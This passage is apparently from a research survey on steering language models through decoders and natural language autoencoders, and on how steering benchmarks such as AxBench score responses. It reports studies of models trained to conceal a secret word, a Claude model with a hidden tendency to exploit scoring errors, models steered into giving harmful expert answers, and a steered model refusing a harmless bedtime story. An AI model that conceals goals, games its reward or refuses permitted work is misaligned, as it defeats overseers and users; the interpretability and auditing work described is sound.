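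| Method | Average gap | Stereotype more likely |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4.05 | 64.3% |
| Prompt | 3.95 | 67.9% |
| Retraining to imitate a steering vector | 4.38 | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased sentences | 4.61 | 64.5% |
| Training to prefer unbiased sentences | 3.82 | 61.7% |
| LatentQA | 3.70 | 60.9% |

LatentQA was the only method with a statistically significant improvement on both measures. Its lead over preference training is about as large as the margins of error, and the steered model still favoured the stereotype in most pairs. On Gemma-3-4b-it, the share of such pairs fell further, from 57.3% to 47.6%. Optimising the decoder's answers therefore also moved two measures that don't involve the decoder in the intended direction.

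LatentQA had mixed results on a sentiment test in which models had to continue negative openings positively and positive openings negatively. A classifier scored the text from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). When the goal was negative text, LatentQA had the best score, 2.41, compared with 2.69 for prompting. When the goal was positive text, it scored 2.83, barely above prompting (2.80) and well below the method that imitates a steering vector (3.19).

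Pan and colleagues also steered Llama to love the Golden Gate Bridge. Asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended the bridge's toll plaza, in more fluent text than a steering vector produced. They give examples of this but no scores. When they steered the model to act as a malicious expert in biology, hacking or chemistry, it gave harmful answers to all 30 harmful requests and to 87% of 30 harmless ones, while the unsteered model gave none. The result for harmless requests is more informative because retraining might weaken a model's refusals whatever the goal, but that alone wouldn't make it give dangerous material to someone who hadn't asked for it.

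### What later work found about decoders

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders of this kind, which they called activation oracles, on more varied data. They added yes/no questions about texts and a task of predicting the words before or after an activation, for about a million examples in total. They then tested whether the oracles could uncover what specially trained models were concealing. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On three of four such auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every other method.

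An oracle can score well by using the activations to reconstruct the text the target model has read, then answering from that text alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this shortcut, known as text inversion, makes oracles hard to evaluate. Karvonen and colleagues tested for it using prompts that contained only an invented person's name, while the facts about that person were in the target model's weights. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, up from about 5% without training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles therefore got some information from the activations that wasn't in the text, though not much.

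Text inversion also matters for steering. If a decoder outputs "empathetic" because it detects sympathetic words in the text, its gradient will lead to activations that resemble those produced by sympathetic words, so the steering is likely to be shallow.

Oracles are also unreliable in ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues report that theirs often guessed wrong and answered even when confidence was low. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that simple changes in the wording of a question can shift scores by 10% in either direction. LatentQA's 15 questions give some protection against this, because an activation has to produce the right answer to all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists generalisation as one of LatentQA's technical challenges, and *Doc2LoRA Provides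 Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and checkpoint. These results all concern reading activations, and Karvonen and colleagues did not use their oracles to steer.

### Satisfying the decoder without changing the behaviour

Even a decoder that reads ordinary activations well can be wrong about activations chosen to satisfy it. Suppose an activation has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and only h₁ affects whether the model asks the student about her situation. The decoder's log-odds of answering "The assistant is empathetic" are

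h₁ + 3h₂ − 5.

At (0, 0), the decoder gives this answer a probability of 0.7%. The smallest change that raises the log-odds by 10 is adding (1, 3), which brings the probability to 99.3%. But nine of those ten points come from h₂, which has no effect on the model's questions. Reaching 99.3% by changing h₁ alone would require adding 10 to it, so adding (1, 3) makes the decoder equally certain but changes the model's behaviour only a tenth as much.

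A decoder could learn to rely on h₂ if both numbers rose together in its training data. It would then be accurate on natural activations and err only when steering moved one number without the other. Image classifiers have the same weakness, since gradient descent can find changes to a picture that people can't see but that change the classifier's label.

Training a LoRA on many instructions makes it harder for the LoRA to exploit quirks of a single prompt, but it could still learn to raise h₂ everywhere. The version that worked best for Pan and colleagues applied the loss to every layer from 0 to 15, although the decoder had been trained to read only layer 15.

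Nobody appears to have measured how often steering improves a decoder's answers without improving the model's behaviour. Pan and colleagues report how the steered models behaved but not how the decoder's answers changed, so readers can't count these cases. Behaviour did change in their experiments, so steering didn't affect only the decoder's answers, but the drop from 64.3% to 60.9% is small enough that steering may still have partly exploited the decoder. One way to measure this would be to compare a steered model with a prompted one when the decoder gives both the same answers with the same confidence. If the steered model showed less of the behaviour on new prompts, the difference would estimate how far steering had exploited the decoder.

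### Natural language autoencoders

LatentQA requires training examples whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, avoided this with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). It has two parts, both based on the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text z, called an explanation, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

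L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR is the reconstructor, whose closest precedent is HyperSteer.

Results usually appear as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares L with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖².

For example, the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an average of (0.5, 0.5). Guessing this average for both gives a squared error of 0.5 each. Reconstructing them as (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) gives a squared error of 0.1 each, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

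The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to better reconstructions.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

An NLA lets researchers specify an intervention by editing text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation at the line break already mentions a rabbit, which suggests that the model has planned the rhyme.

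They rewrote the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and subtracting one from the other gave a direction:

Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original).

They rescaled Δ to a chosen fraction α of the activation's own length and added it at the line break only:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

For example, let the reconstructions be (0.6, 0.8) for the original text and (0.9, 0.4) for the edited one. Then Δ = (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5. If h = (3, 4), with length 5, and α = 0.5, the added vector has length 2.5. It is therefore (1.5, −2), and h′ = (4.5, 2). The rescaling discards the original length of Δ, so an edit that barely changes the reconstruction produces as large an added vector as one that changes it a lot.

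At α = 0.5 and above, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and one added a note that it intended slightly humorous context. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a success rate of roughly 50% and suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be reconstructed imperfectly. Replacing the activation entirely with the rescaled reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but the same method consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at a layer already linked to planning.

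Even a clean success here is only partial. One steered line, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", doesn't rhyme with "grab it" because the edit replaced the planned word but not the line it had to rhyme with. A score based on the last word would not reflect the missing rhyme.

### Changing a reward to a penalty

Since "mouse" appeared in the edited text, the vector might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

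Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation at the end of that code so that it described even numbers as penalised. They averaged the resulting vectors over five explanations and added the average at that one token. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. Nothing in the edit should directly favour odd numbers. They conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward, and that this belief influenced its choice of number.

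Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker interpretation. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had said that even numbers are penalized. The state at that token would then influence the answer without necessarily being a belief. An even simpler possibility is that the vector merely erases the information about the reward. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the code, so erasing that information would also produce odd numbers. The random vector only partly controls for this, because it wouldn't target that information.

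The original behaviour was also brittle. It changed with the size of the reward and with small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

### From one edit to a reusable vector

Each of these edits applied to one token of one prompt, but a goal such as "be empathetic and supportive" covers many conversations. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, turned edits into a fixed vector meant to stop reasoning models from checking their work unnecessarily. An NLA for the small model Qwen3-1.7B produced explanations that end with a prediction of the upcoming text, and Vitenko replaced that prediction with one in which the solution simply continues.

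Single edits had the effects their wording suggests. At points where the model had gone on to write "Wait", an edit predicting a continuation lowered the share of next paragraphs that opened with doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%, while a random vector lowered it only to 94.1%. At ordinary points, an edit predicting doubt raised the share from 8.8% to 35.1%, while a random vector lowered it to 6.5%. This is stronger evidence than the rabbit experiment that the meaning of an edit matters, because opposite edits moved the share in opposite directions, one where doubt was common and the other where it was rare.

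Vitenko then averaged the continuation edits from 35 points in a single solution and added the result at paragraph breaks in other problems:

| Test | Reduction in length | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 45.8% | −0.8 |
| Harder problems (MATH-500) | 31.3% | −3.1 |
| Competition problems | 14.1% | −7.0 |

On the school problems, a prompt asking for concise answers reduced length by 34.9% with almost no loss of accuracy.

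The aim was to remove useless checks and keep necessary ones, but the measure only counted paragraphs that open with English expressions of doubt. On MATH-500 the count fell by 88.9%, and accuracy fell too. The drop in accuracy is consistent with the vector removing useful checks, although Vitenko's tests don't isolate that cause. On competition problems the steered model also switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts, and the count doesn't include doubts expressed in Chinese.

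Vitenko did not test whether the explanations had to come from real activations. Handwritten texts might have worked just as well, in which case the reconstructor would be a text-to-vector network much like HyperSteer. The edits also required someone to decide what should replace the model's doubts.

### Reconstruction without description

The NLA loss doesn't require an explanation to have any meaningful relation to the activation, or even to be readable. In some early runs, the text turned to gibberish while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this in two ways. Before the main training, they trained both parts on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model reading a text would be tracking. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's word choices close to those it had learned from the summaries.

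Readable explanations could still contain a private code. However, paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French lowered the fraction of variance explained (FVE) only slightly, so most of the information the reconstructor uses is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

That meaning need not be true. Šekrst and Geld argue that a false description can still identify an activation, which is all that reconstruction requires. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that training compares each reconstruction with a single target activation, not a set of alternatives. Training therefore doesn't reward an explanation for ruling out other accounts.

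False claims are common. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim damaged reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference was noisy. The researchers could check these claims only against the text, and claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to verify.

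False details in an explanation may do less harm when steering a model than when interpreting its activations. In the rabbit experiment, the explanation mentioned a "Foolish poetry!" heading that wasn't in the prompt. The heading appeared in both the original and edited explanations, so much of its effect should cancel in the subtraction. By the same reasoning, successful steering is evidence only for the edited part of an explanation.

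### Training an autoencoder on false explanations

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent study from the summer 2026 cohort of the MATS research programme, tested how much NLAs depend on Claude's initial guesses. It trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B using different sets of guesses. In one set, every guess ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Training removed this sentence within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that is the same for every activation can't help to identify one.

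Another set consisted of guesses that Claude had tried to make entirely false. Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of the trained NLAs' claims were true of the text:

| Initial guesses | FVE before main training | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, but one produced about eleven times as many true claims. Training for reconstruction also made the normal NLA's text less truthful.

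One explanation is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a few accurate words. Even the false guesses usually quoted the last token correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each normal guess, which describes that token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the text in regular ways that the reconstructor learns to use. If so, editing a word might not move the activation in the direction the word's meaning suggests. The study didn't test steering, so this is speculation.

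These NLAs were much less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6, for which 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were true. They used a small, older model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup for the same model. The results show that a high FVE doesn't guarantee truthful explanations, but they don't show that every NLA is as unreliable as these.

### Evidence that the explanations are informative

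Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations became better at revealing known facts, such as a user's occupation, during training. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on one classification test. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all these tests, so the tests show that the explanations contain information but not that an NLA is needed to obtain it.

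The audits are more convincing. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their replies had not. In another test, a version of Haiku 3.5 had a hidden tendency to exploit known errors in the system that scored it. Auditing agents with an NLA could identify the root cause without access to the training data, but agents with SAEs could not do this reliably. Auditors can tolerate many false details in the explanations if one theme leads to something they can check independently.

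*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that explanations from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can contain information that is hard to get by simply asking the model. Qwen3-8B identified the native language of an essay's author, or the period of a book, more accurately from NLA explanations than from the text itself. But the score for book periods fell after the first 100 training steps, even as reconstruction continued to improve. Adding a late stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the explanations more accurate, but also made them less likely to mention a concept added to the activations with a steering vector.

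## How a response can score well without meeting the goal

The comparisons of HyperSteer, FLAS and prompting used scores from AxBench, and many later steering papers also use its ratings. A language model produces these ratings by applying a short written rubric to each response. How well a high score reflects a user's goal depends on the rubric's criteria.

### From answer letters to open-ended text

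Early steering research used narrower measures. Panickssery and colleagues recorded the probability of an answer letter. Turner and colleagues, when steering a model toward weddings, counted words such as "bride" and "honeymoon". In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) criticised both approaches because a word count works only for behaviours with a vocabulary of their own, and a multiple-choice result may not carry over to conversation. Pres, Ruis and colleagues steered Llama 2 to be more corrigible and asked it to approve a change to a more formal tone. The model approved the change when the question came with two lettered answers, but when the question had no answer options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

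Pres and colleagues say a good evaluation should use open-ended text, take account of the model's probabilities, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include a baseline such as the unsteered model. Probabilities matter because a single sampled response can hide a change. In one test, they steered the model to be short-sighted and asked it to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. The model chose to wait, but at the point of decision "immediate" was as probable as "latter", at 0.39 each. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the model's ten most likely words.

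Their method measured how steering changed the likelihood of replies that GPT-4 had written in advance. The corrigibility vector made uncooperative replies slightly less likely but did not make corrigible ones more likely. This is useful evidence that earlier results were overstated, though the likelihood of GPT-4's replies is an indirect measure of what Llama 2 would write itself. The vector also came from multiple-choice examples, which may partly explain the failure. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) built vectors from full responses, and Gemma 2 9B's corrigibility score on open-ended questions rose from 0.59 to 0.97 out of 1.

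AxBench, published the following year, adopted open-ended text, a common scale for all concepts, and comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues also subtract the unsteered model's score. Both use a judge to rate sampled text, so their concept scores do not meet the requirement to consider probabilities.

### What the AxBench judge rates

For each combination of model and layer, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 SAE labels from Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring such features. Most methods train on 144 examples per concept, half of them responses into which GPT-4o-mini has worked the concept and half the model's own ordinary responses. The steered model then answers ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests such as explaining natural selection. GPT-4o-mini gives each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2:

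| Rating | What the judge receives | What it rates | What it must disregard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Concept and response | Whether the concept is "clearly incorporated" | Grammar and logical coherence |
| Instruction | Instruction and response | Whether the response is on the instruction's topic | Grammar, coherence and informativeness |
| Fluency | Response only | Whether the text reads naturally | Completeness, relevance, wider coherence and informativeness |

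No rating covers whether the response is true, and all three prompts tell the judge to ignore some form of coherence. A fluent, on-topic answer that makes no sense as a whole could therefore receive full marks.

The judge also never receives the concept and the instruction together. This hardly matters for "references to Java interfaces", but for "be empathetic and supportive" it means the judge rating empathy can't see the student's message. If a reply includes a question about whether her tutor knew about her father, the judge has no basis for rating it above a general expression of sorrow, even though the question fits her situation better.

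Wu and colleagues separated the ratings because, when they tried a single combined rating, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reuses the rubric and also makes a separate call for each rating, so that one can't influence another. But with separate calls, no rating can measure whether the concept suits the request.

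### Which methods scored best

The table gives average overall scores for the main methods across two layers of each of two Gemma 2 models. The maximum is 2.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning applied to activations) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (learned vector) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
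| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 |

Prompting scored highest on AxBench, followed by fine-tuning and the best learned vector, with SAEs far behind. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to inaccurate labels, and Arad and colleagues later got much better SAE scores by discarding features that barely affect the output. Yang and colleagues found that some newer methods, including one that learns to vary a vector's strength from token to token, beat prompting on the AxBench score, but not when the evaluation includes a wider range of side effects.

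The ranking measures how successfully a method gets a concept into an answer. The prompting baseline shared this aim, since its template had GPT-4o-mini write a prompt that would make the model mention the concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question". That makes the comparison fair, but someone who wanted an empathetic assistant would write a different prompt.

### How the three ratings combine

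The overall score for a response is the harmonic mean of its concept, instruction and fluency ratings, C, I and F:

S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

with S = 0 if any rating is 0. For ratings of 2, 1 and 2, this gives 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5.

| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
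| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |

The harmonic mean reliably penalises responses that fail completely on any one rating. Wu and colleagues, for example, steered a model toward "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" and asked it to explain natural selection. One method produced gibberish that contained phrases such as "a good time". The judge gave it 1 for the concept but 0 for instruction and fluency, so its overall score was 0.

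A partial failure can score close to a much more useful answer. Steered with an SAE feature, the model called natural selection "a resounding success" and praised the engagement of its "attendees", as if reviewing a conference. This response received ratings of 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. A prompted answer that compared evolution to a sculptor but went on to explain how birds' beaks adapt received 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5. A reader who wanted to learn about natural selection would see a much larger difference between the two. FLAS's reply about the invented Nietzsche framework also scored 1.20, so it must have received one rating of 2 and two of 1.

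A barely relevant answer that fully expresses a concept ties with a relevant answer that partly expresses it. Suppose the stock condolences receive 2 for empathy and 1 for relevance, while the practical reply about the exam, with its one sentence of sympathy, receives 1 for empathy and 2 for relevance. If both are fluent, both score 1.5 overall. If the judge decided that mentioning her father was enough to make the condolences clearly relevant, they would score 2 and win.

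This tie disappears if researchers report the concept rating separately, as *Steerable by Design* (2026) does. It uses the three AxBench ratings, with the newer model gpt-5.6-luna as judge, but combines only the two other than the concept rating. Readers can therefore see whether a method gained on the concept by losing relevance.

The rule about zeros can also penalise a model for correctly leaving an answer alone. A clear explanation of natural selection with no trace of the concept scores 0, the same as gibberish. That is reasonable when the goal is to mention a topic in every answer, but most people who ask for an empathetic assistant wouldn't want a biology lesson to change much.

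### Topics, words and traits

The goal of many AxBench concepts is to mention something, as with "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts". A response that contains such references or terms does what the label describes, even if awkwardly.

Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect whether a text contained one of these concepts, using only word counts. It scored 0.914, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.942 for the best method that used activations. They suggest that the classifier benefits from regularities in text written by language models. Even so, word choice was nearly enough to identify the concepts as GPT-4o-mini had expressed them.

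To guard against reliance on words, the detection test included difficult negative examples, written by GPT-4o-mini, in which a word related to the concept appeared in an unrelated sense. The steering test has no equivalent check for whether a steered model uses the concept's vocabulary in the wrong sense. *MAxBench* (2026) adds a different check that counts how many distinct instances of a concept appear across the responses. It still counts mentions, but it rewards variety, so a model steered toward animals would score less well if it mentioned only cats.

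Honesty is harder to measure because no set of words makes a statement honest. "The museum is open today" may be honest or a lie, depending on what the speaker believes. Empathy similarly depends on the other person's circumstances.

Hundia and colleagues ran into this difference when they tried to build training data in the AxBench style by having a language model edit an ordinary response to add the target behaviour. The method assumes that the original response lacks the behaviour. That assumption is safe for mentions of a landmark, but an ordinary response may already be sycophantic or short-sighted. In one pair, about choosing between one chocolate cake today and two later, the edited response favoured the immediate cake, but the original didn't choose to wait. They got better vectors by instructing the model to show the behaviour in one response and its opposite in the other.

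### Naming, exaggeration and broken text

The judge gave the gibberish about natural selection 1 out of 2 for the concept because it contained pleasant words, even though it described no enjoyable experience. This is a small documented case of a text getting credit for naming a concept without expressing it. The harmonic mean removed that credit only because the text was also unreadable and off topic.

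A judge might give a high empathy rating to a fluent reply that only sounds empathetic, but this is less certain because it rests on an argument rather than direct evidence. The rubric allows it, but the rated examples in the AxBench paper all concern positive sentiment. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues, in which vectors built from descriptions of risk-takers changed questionnaire answers but not gameplay.

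An exaggerated response can score well when the scale has no level for too much of a trait. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate the presence of 20 concepts from 0 (absent) to 100 (strongly present). Their definition of "humorous" includes joking "even when a serious or technical response is required". Someone who asks for a humorous assistant probably wants fewer jokes than that. AxBench's scale encourages exaggeration less because a response gets the maximum score of 2 once the concept is fully present.

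Robertson and colleagues average the concept score with a coherence score, which penalises some kinds of excess but not falsehood. In the coherence prompt, they tell the judge that a completely incorrect answer can still score 100. When they prompted Gemma 3 27B to fabricate facts, its responses averaged 93 for hallucination and 86 for coherence. False answers can therefore score well, as in the earlier pirate demonstration, where the reply with every fact wrong still scored highly.

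An ordinary average also lets a strong concept score make up for poor coherence. For self-deprecation, prompted responses averaged 89 for the concept and 48 for coherence, which gives an overall score of 68. The rubric describes a coherence of 50 as rambling and somewhat confused. Robertson and colleagues tried a third score for relevance but dropped it because it usually fell along with coherence and did not change the ranking of interventions.

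A judge can also give credit to text that has broken down into repetition. Hundia and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 9B with a question about whether it would accept a change to its style. At a steering strength of 2, the response was an enthusiastic yes and received the maximum corrigibility score, +5 on a scale from −5 to +5. At a strength of 10, the response began by expressing readiness to try, then repeated variations of "What's gonna make it even better?" until it ended. GPT-4o-mini scored this text 0 for fluency but still gave it +3 for corrigibility.

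The score is understandable because the opening expresses willingness. But a system that chose its strength by corrigibility alone would rate the looping text fairly highly. To prevent this, Hundia and colleagues accept a combination of layer and strength only if more than 28 of its 32 responses score at least 1 for fluency. The filter should catch most obvious collapses, but it would miss a fluent reply that the judge had misread.

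They also published a fluent reply that seems to be scored wrongly. When asked to choose between a small reward now and a larger one in a year, the unsteered model replied that it could not want rewards. By their own definitions this should score about 0, for no clear preference, but the judge gave it −5, the score for long-term thinking. The steered model chose the immediate reward and scored +5, so the measured change was 10 points when 5 would have been more accurate. Scoring errors in the baseline, like those in the steered text, can exaggerate the effect of steering.

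### Choosing the strength that scores best

Every steering method needs a strength, and researchers usually choose it by trying several. If they then report the winning score from that comparison, part of it is luck. Suppose 50 settings are equally good, but each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring setting will appear about 4.5 points better than it is.

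AxBench guards against choosing an intervention strength that scored well by luck. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on the other five. A lucky result is unlikely to recur on the second set. But the same judge scores both sets, so a strength that benefits from a consistent judging error will do well on both.

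Robertson and colleagues searched 50 combinations of layer and strength, using the judge's average score on 100 questions, and reported the best score from that same search. This affects their estimate of how good the setting is more than their main question, which is how quickly a search finds a good one. They do acknowledge the problem for their prompting baseline, calling the best of five prompts an optimistic upper bound. Yang and colleagues also chose strengths on their full evaluation set and acknowledge some optimism, but they chose only one strength per method, averaged over all its concepts, which makes a high score by chance much less likely. None of these papers measured how much this selection inflated the scores.

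### One description for the vector and the judge

Robertson and colleagues followed the persona-vector pipeline, in which one written definition shapes both the vector and the judge's rubric. When prompted with the generated instructions, Gemma 3 27B averaged more than 90 out of 100 on 17 of the 20 concepts. But instructions and a rubric derived from the same definition should produce high scores whether or not the definition is good. Nobody has shown how often this hides a real failure. Finding out would require scoring the same responses against a definition the user wrote independently.

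*MetaSteer* (2026) notes that steering researchers often use the same model to generate text and to judge it. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini writes the training responses and the steering prompts and then gives the ratings, so a response may score well because it matches that model's habits of expression. *PERSONA* describes a related problem, "evaluation circularity", in which a judge may share biases with the steered model that people don't have. To check for this, the study compared its judge with three human experts and a model from another company on 200 responses, and found close agreement. This is good evidence that the scores don't depend on one judge's quirks, but a second judge using the same definition can't reveal what the definition omits.

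### How well judges agree with people

LLM judges have a reasonable defence, because a large benchmark needs ratings of far more responses than people could read, and people also disagree with one another. Several comparisons with human ratings are also broadly encouraging. For *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), reviewers compared 320 pairs of steered and unsteered outputs without knowing which was which. The judge's agreement with the reviewers' majority verdict had a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *MetaSteer* reports a correlation of about 0.70 on 50 outputs, with one human annotator. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Two people agreed with each other 94.8% of the time but with the judge only 78.55% of the time, so human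 disagreement can't explain most of the judge's errors.

Some validation studies test only easy cases. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) asked people to compare responses that the judge had scored below 20 with ones it had scored above 70. *Steering at the Source* (2026) paired responses that had trait scores above 80 with ones that scored 10 to 30. Agreement between people and the judge on such pairs confirms that large differences are real, but competing methods often differ by much less. On the larger Gemma model, for example, FLAS beat prompting by 0.022 on a scale of 0 to 2.

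A judge that agrees with people about one trait may not agree with them about another. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steered a model to write requests more like a human user's, and six people rated each of 200 requests. The correlation between their average rating and the judge's was 0.80 for brevity but only 0.44 for informality. The raters also agreed with one another much less about informality. Empathy is probably more like informality than brevity, since it can't be measured by counting words.

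The choice of judge affects the size of a score more than the ranking. Robertson and colleagues had three models score the same 88,000 responses. The judges' average concept scores were 59, 48 and 40, but their scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.94 across settings of layer and strength. A concept score of 60 therefore means little by itself, while a clear difference between two settings is more informative. Still, all three judges agreed on the best setting for only 9 of the 20 concepts.

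These studies mostly test whether a judge applies a rubric as people would. In the persona-subspace study, for example, the human raters received the same definition and scoring criteria as the judge. If those criteria had equated empathy with validating feelings, the raters and the judge could have agreed perfectly on a high score for the stock condolences. A stricter test would show raters the student's message and the user's original request, without a rubric, and ask which reply better met the request. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) notes that large human studies of emotional and stylistic steering are lacking.

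## Testing the behaviour on new prompts and measuring side effects

One vector might add condolences to every reply, while another makes the model consider the user's situation. Both could get the same empathy score on a message from someone in distress. They would differ on prompts where offering condolences would be out of place or would mean ignoring an important fact.

### Where the behaviour should and should not appear

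Suppose a tester sends four messages from the student to a model steered with the condolence vector:

| Message | A good reply | Likely reply with the condolence vector |
|---|---|---|
| Her father is in hospital, her exam is on Friday, and her tutor has refused to move it | Brief sympathy and help with the clash of dates | Sympathy and general advice |
| The same, but the tutor has agreed to move the exam | Brief sympathy, with no advice about deferral | Nearly the same sympathy and advice |
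| Her father is home and she has passed the exam | Congratulations | Sympathy for a difficult time |
| She asks which form she needs for a tax refund | The name of the form | Sympathy about paperwork, then the form |

The last two messages test specificity, meaning whether the behaviour stays absent where nobody wants it. The message about the moved exam tests whether the reply depends on the facts. It differs from the original in only one detail, so if the reply barely changes, the model probably didn't use that detail.

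In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) tested specificity for refusal and honesty. They make their vectors from word-association clues. To move a model from "treasury" to "bank", for example, they contrast a prompt to guess a word from "money, finance, teller, account" with one that gives the clues "money, finance, bonds, reserve". As with other contrastive pairs, what the two prompts share should mostly cancel. They tested 15 such target words on Llama-3.1-8B with unfinished sentences, and GPT-4o scored the shift to the target word out of 2. The average score was 1.28 when the sentence called for the target word, 0.66 when it called for the related word, and 0.18 when it called for neither.

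For behaviours, they contrasted "refusal" with "comply", "explain" and "roleplay", and "honest" with "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep". Each behaviour had 120 related prompts, where the model should show it, and 100 unrelated prompts, where it should not. For refusal, the related prompts were harmful requests and the unrelated prompts were harmless ones. For honesty, the related prompts were leading claims, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory, and the unrelated prompts were reasonable opinions. GPT-4o scored how clearly each reply refused or disagreed, again out of 2. They compared their method with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues built from multiple-choice pairs.

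| Method | Refusal, related | Refusal, unrelated | Disagreement, related | Disagreement, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| CAA | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Word-association vector | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

CAA also raised refusal by 0.50 on harmless requests, compared with 0.20 for the word-association vector. Testing only the related prompts would miss these side effects, and both methods would appear to work. Under CAA, the model declined to write a bedtime story about a friendly dragon. It also questioned the authorship of *Hamlet* when a user said that Shakespeare wrote it.

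The unrelated prompts are especially useful for testing honesty. A model could score well on false claims by starting every reply with "Actually", but it would then dispute true claims too. This was a risk because the clues for "honest" included "actually", "no" and "wrong". With the word-association vector, disagreement rose by 1.15 on the related prompts and by only 0.18 on reasonable opinions, so most of the effect didn't come from the model disagreeing with everything.

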